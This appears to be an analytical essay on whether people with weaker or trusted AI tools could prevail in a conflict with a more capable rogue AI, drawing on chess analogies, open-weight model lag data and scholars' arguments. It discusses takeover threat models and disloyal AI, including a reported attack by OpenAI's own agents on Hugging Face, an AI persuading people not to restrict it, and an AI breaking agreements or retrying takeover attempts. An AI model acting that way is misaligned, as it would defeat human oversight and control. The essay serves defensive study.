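Suppose a project requires 60 decisions. An agent needs one minute for each, and a person checking a tool's proposals adds ten minutes. If nothing else takes time, the agent finishes in an hour and the team in 11 hours. If a day-long experiment follows each decision, both take about 60 days, and the team finishes only ten hours later. This supports Grace's view that the gap would be small for large tasks such as scientific research.

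A conflict would probably also include fast tasks, and the side that starts it has some control over the pace. An attack on a computer network could succeed before a person reads the first warning. People could let their own AI respond without asking them, but they would then be relying on an agent.

### Does long-range planning favour the AI?

Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer, because distant events are hard for anyone to predict. Sophisticated weather models are much better than simple ones over a few days, but that advantage disappears further ahead. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where the outcome depends on many unpredictable people.

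Barak and Edelman support this with cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average, but earned only a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, we would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

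Ability may still help, since chief executives' scores in the same data rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. But companies also choose leaders for experience and connections, so the scores partly reflect who gets the job. Comparisons among people also can't show what a planner far beyond human ability could achieve.

The argument from unpredictability is better, but it applies mostly to elaborate plans made in advance. An AI could instead respond to events as they happen and do slightly better than people each time. Suppose a conflict consists of small, independent contests, the AI has a 52% chance of winning each one, and whoever wins more of them wins overall.

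| Number of small contests | AI's chance of winning overall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |

This advantage can build up without anyone seeing far ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that people would use short-term AI in each of the small contests. That is a good answer if people's AI is as good as the opponent's, but their argument about planning doesn't establish that it would be.

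Recent progress also gives their argument mixed support. By OpenAI's own estimates, its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks and 13% of those lasting four to eight hours in March 2026. By October, the figures were 46% and 35%. The agents still did worse on the longer tasks, but their success rate on them rose from 57% to 76% of their rate on the shorter ones. Results on tasks that take hours are only weak evidence about strategies that take years.

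### Who would have the better AI?

In the weaker-tool case, suppose people's AI is d months of AI progress behind the opponent, and the person improves the team as much as h months of progress would. The two sides are evenly matched when h equals d. No study has measured h this way, but estimates of d exist for one group of tools.

These tools are open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them without permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares such models with the best closed models on an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* gives separate estimates for cybersecurity and for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to reach scores closed models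 had already achieved.

| Estimate | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |

A person who contributed the equivalent of four months of progress would make up for the lag in general ability but not the lag in cybersecurity, which probably matters more in a conflict with an AI.

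A few months can make a large difference at the current pace. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in the seven months from March to October. If progress was steady, a system four months old would have completed about 33% of these tasks, compared with 46% for the newest.

The true lag may also be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and suggests that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. But the paper also notes that companies hosting open models may run them in a degraded form, which would exaggerate the gap.

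Besides using open models, anyone can pay to use a closed one. A developer can also use its newest model before releasing it. But if that model is the opponent, the developer has to use an older system or ask a competitor for help.

#### Restrictions on the best tools

Restrictions can also leave people with a weaker tool when a better one exists. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about research by the analyst firm RedMonk, describes a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model without those restrictions.

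According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, a large group of its own agents probably carried out the attack. This makes the incident the closest real example of people with a weaker AI defending themselves against more capable agents. We can't infer from it how much better Hugging Face would have done with a stronger model, but it shows that safeguards against misuse can stop defenders from using the best systems when they need them.

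Delays in publishing weights are another problem. According to @IT, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1. Across developers, the delays have grown longer, and the reasons for them have shifted from safety checks towards commercial interests.

Governments may restrict access too. Nearly all the most capable open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, and in July the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Such a ban could leave those companies with weaker tools.

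#### Many developers and many copies

Several developers have models near the frontier, so a rogue AI would probably face competitors' models that were nearly as capable. People could also run many copies of a weaker AI, but as with a team's chess engines, the copies help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one AI reviewer catches 20% of harmful software changes. Ten reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would catch 89%, while ten copies that all miss the same changes would still catch only 20%.

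Using models from different developers should help more than running extra copies of one model, but different models can share weaknesses, as Go engines do.

People also control most computing hardware, at least at the start, so they could give their AI more computing time and limit the opponent's. If each doubling of speed is worth 25 to 60 Elo points, as in the 2014 grandmaster matches, closing a 200-point gap would take 10 to 256 times as much computing power. This range comes from old chess engines, so it is only an illustration. More computing power also won't necessarily correct errors in how a system evaluates a situation.

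### A strong tool that may not be loyal

People could avoid the lag by using an AI as strong as the opponent, if they could trust it. Grace argues that people don't understand AI systems well enough to know their values, so employers may prefer people with simpler tools for jobs that require trust. In a conflict, people could end up with the weaker AI for the same reason.

The Elo formula gives a rough way to compare a strong AI that might be disloyal with a weaker one that people trust. Suppose the strong AI equals the opponent, so that people have an expected score of 0.50 if it is loyal, and zero if it is disloyal. If the chance of disloyalty is q, their expected score with it is 0.50 × (1 − q). People should prefer the strong AI only if this is higher than their expected score with the trusted one.

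| Trusted AI's deficit | Expected score with the trusted AI | Stronger AI is worth using if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.36 | 28% |
| 200 points | 0.24 | 52% |
| 400 points | 0.09 | 82% |

The further the trusted AI falls behind, the more risk of betrayal people have reason to accept. If their trusted tool is 400 points behind, it gives them so little chance that they would do better with a system that was more likely than not to betray them.

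These figures make the stronger AI look better than it is. A disloyal AI might cause more harm than the loss of a single contest, for example by helping the opponent gain control of computers. Disloyalty would also be likely if people's AI were a copy of the opponent or closely related to it, because the same training would have produced both, and hostility in one would be evidence that the other was hostile too.

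A compromise is to let the stronger AI propose actions and have people and a trusted AI check them. Barak and Edelman note that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, even though discovering it took scientists enormous effort.

This compromise works best when someone can test the work or prove it correct. But Barak and Edelman describe a chess engine's queen sacrifice whose only full explanation may be an enormous tree of possible moves. If the checker can't follow the explanation, people have to trust the move or reject it. Rejecting every such proposal is safer, but loses much of the benefit of a stronger AI. The compromise therefore seems more promising for engineering than for strategy.

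Barak and Edelman also suggest extracting short-term abilities from a long-term AI, which could keep most of its usefulness while making it less dangerous. They point to early research that identifies useful components inside neural networks. To rely on this in a conflict, people would need to show that the extracted part was nearly as capable as the original and didn't pursue the original's goals.

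Training an AI only on short-term tasks may not guarantee loyalty either. Barak and Edelman accept that this could accidentally produce an AI with long-term goals, but they expect preventing that to be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals. Critics are less confident, because an AI with its own goals might still do well on every training task, in which case its good results would be weak evidence of loyalty.

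### How would a conflict differ from a game?

Even if we knew which side had the better AI, chess and Go would be an imperfect guide to the outcome. Some of the differences between these games and a real conflict help people, and others help the AI.

| Feature | Chess and Go | Conflict with an AI | Who it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The clock limits both players | Either side may be able to force the pace | The AI, when events move fast |
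| Hidden information | Both players see the whole board | Each side knows things the other doesn't | Unclear |
| Number of parties | Two | Many people, governments and AI systems | People at first, if they cooperate |
| Chance | None in the rules | Accidents and unpredictable events | The weaker side, if few events decide the outcome |
| Headroom | Large above human play | Varies by task | The weaker side, where it is small |
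| Rules | Fixed | People can change laws and access | People at first |
| Bargaining | Little beyond agreeing a draw | Both sides may gain from a deal | The weaker side |
| Finality | Players can start another game | One defeat may be permanent | The side that can survive its failures |

It is hard to say which side would benefit more from hidden information. People can inspect the AI's computers but may not be able to work out its goals from them. The AI may understand people better than they understand it, because people have written so much about themselves.

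#### The number of parties

Grace argues that human power comes less from individual intelligence than from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect an AI slightly more intelligent than one person to outdo a whole society.

This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by a single, slightly superhuman system, but a weaker one against a takeover by 100,000 copies working together. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI thinking matters, and she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing society's knowledge. But AI systems might not share the same goals, and some might side with people. Some people might also help the AI.

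#### Changeable rules

People decide whether AI systems may own property, receive wages or hold positions of authority. Grace argues that AI systems without these rights could have difficulty turning intelligence into power. Any money an AI system earned would go to its owner, and other people could refuse to deal with it.

People can change the rules after falling behind, which is an advantage no chess player has. But they have to agree on the new rules and enforce them. An AI could try to persuade them not to, and AI has already proved more persuasive than elite human debaters in text conversations.

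#### Headroom

Headroom is how much performance can improve beyond a given level of skill. Grace's simplest example is tic-tac-toe, where a competent person already plays perfectly, so no AI can do better. If the tasks that decided a conflict were like this, a weaker tool would be good enough.

She expects more headroom in competitive tasks, because each side benefits from being better than the other, no matter how good both already are. Some defensive work may still have a ceiling. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with short-term AI could greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. Even a far more capable attacker can't find a flaw that a correct proof rules out.

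The attacker could still target anything the proof doesn't cover, including the hardware and the people who use the software. But defenders no longer have to be as capable as the attacker to protect the parts the proof covers, so verification is one of the more promising ways for a weaker side to offset part of its disadvantage.

#### Room for bargaining

In *How To Become A Centaur*, Case (2018) objects to treating relations between people and AI as a chess game, because one player's gain in chess is always the other's loss. In most real-world situations, both sides can gain, so people might not need to be as strong as an AI to get an acceptable result.

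Suppose people and an AI are in conflict over something worth 100 units. The AI would win a fight 90% of the time, and the fight would destroy 20 units. On average, the AI would get 72 units from fighting and people would get 8. A deal that gives people between 8 and 28 units is better for both sides.

People can gain from bargaining even when they would probably lose a fight. But the deal has to last, and an AI that expects to become stronger may prefer to wait, or to break the agreement later. Bargaining also fails if the AI wants something people can't accept losing, such as complete control.

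#### Whether one loss is final

The record in Go shows how useful it is to fail many times before succeeding. People might not be able to do that against an AI. If they have a 95% chance of stopping each attempt to take control, they have only a 36% chance of stopping 20 in a row.

The AI's failures could be final too. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of leading people to find the AI responsible and shut it down permanently. Its chance of ever succeeding is then only about 10%, even if it keeps trying until it is shut down.

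But people may have to deal with more than one dangerous AI. If ten such systems appeared one after another, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. To stay safe over a long period, people would have to improve their defences after each attempt, or stop developers from creating more dangerous systems.

### Could people stay ahead in some fields?

People may stop being useful in some fields sooner than in others. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) suggest in *Cyborg Periods* that each field can pass through several stages. In the "human period", people clearly outperform AI. In the "cyborg period", teams outperform both people and AI alone. In the "AI period", human help adds almost nothing or makes the result worse. They place chess and Go in the AI period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and leading a company in the human period.

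The order in which fields change could affect who wins a later conflict. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that the risk would be lower if AI improved people's ability to cooperate before it greatly increased anyone's power. They also hope that research on making AI do what people intend will advance faster than research on making it more capable.

A comment on their essay proposes a test for which period a field is in, based on the best way to divide $1,000 between human and AI work on a project. The field is in the cyborg period if the best division includes some of each, and still would if either became ten times more expensive. It is in the AI period if moving even one more dollar to human work would make the result worse.

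By this test, AI research still seems to be in the cyborg period. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October 2026. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. That is a large share, but it suggests that the remaining people were worth keeping.

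Progress also varies within the same field. OpenAI's agents succeeded by themselves in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that required writing code for the systems that run finished models. A person could therefore be almost unnecessary for one part of a job and essential for another.

Case gives a more general reason to expect people to remain better at something, based on a machine learning theorem that no problem-solving method can do better than chance across all possible problems. Every kind of intelligence therefore has to specialise. But those problems include vast numbers that nobody will ever face. An AI could be worse than people at some of these and still be better at everything that mattered in a conflict.

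The synergy between people and AI in a cyborg period also doesn't guarantee an even contest. People could lead in a field when both sides have the same AI, but still lose there if their AI is seven months behind.

Leading in only a few fields could still protect people if the AI had to succeed in all of them. Suppose a takeover required success in four fields, such as hacking, persuasion, manufacturing and military strategy, and the AI had a 70% chance in each. If the results were independent, it would have a 24% chance of succeeding in all four, and cutting its chance in one field to 10% would reduce that to about 3%. But success in one field could make the others easier, and the AI might find a plan that avoids the field where people are strongest.
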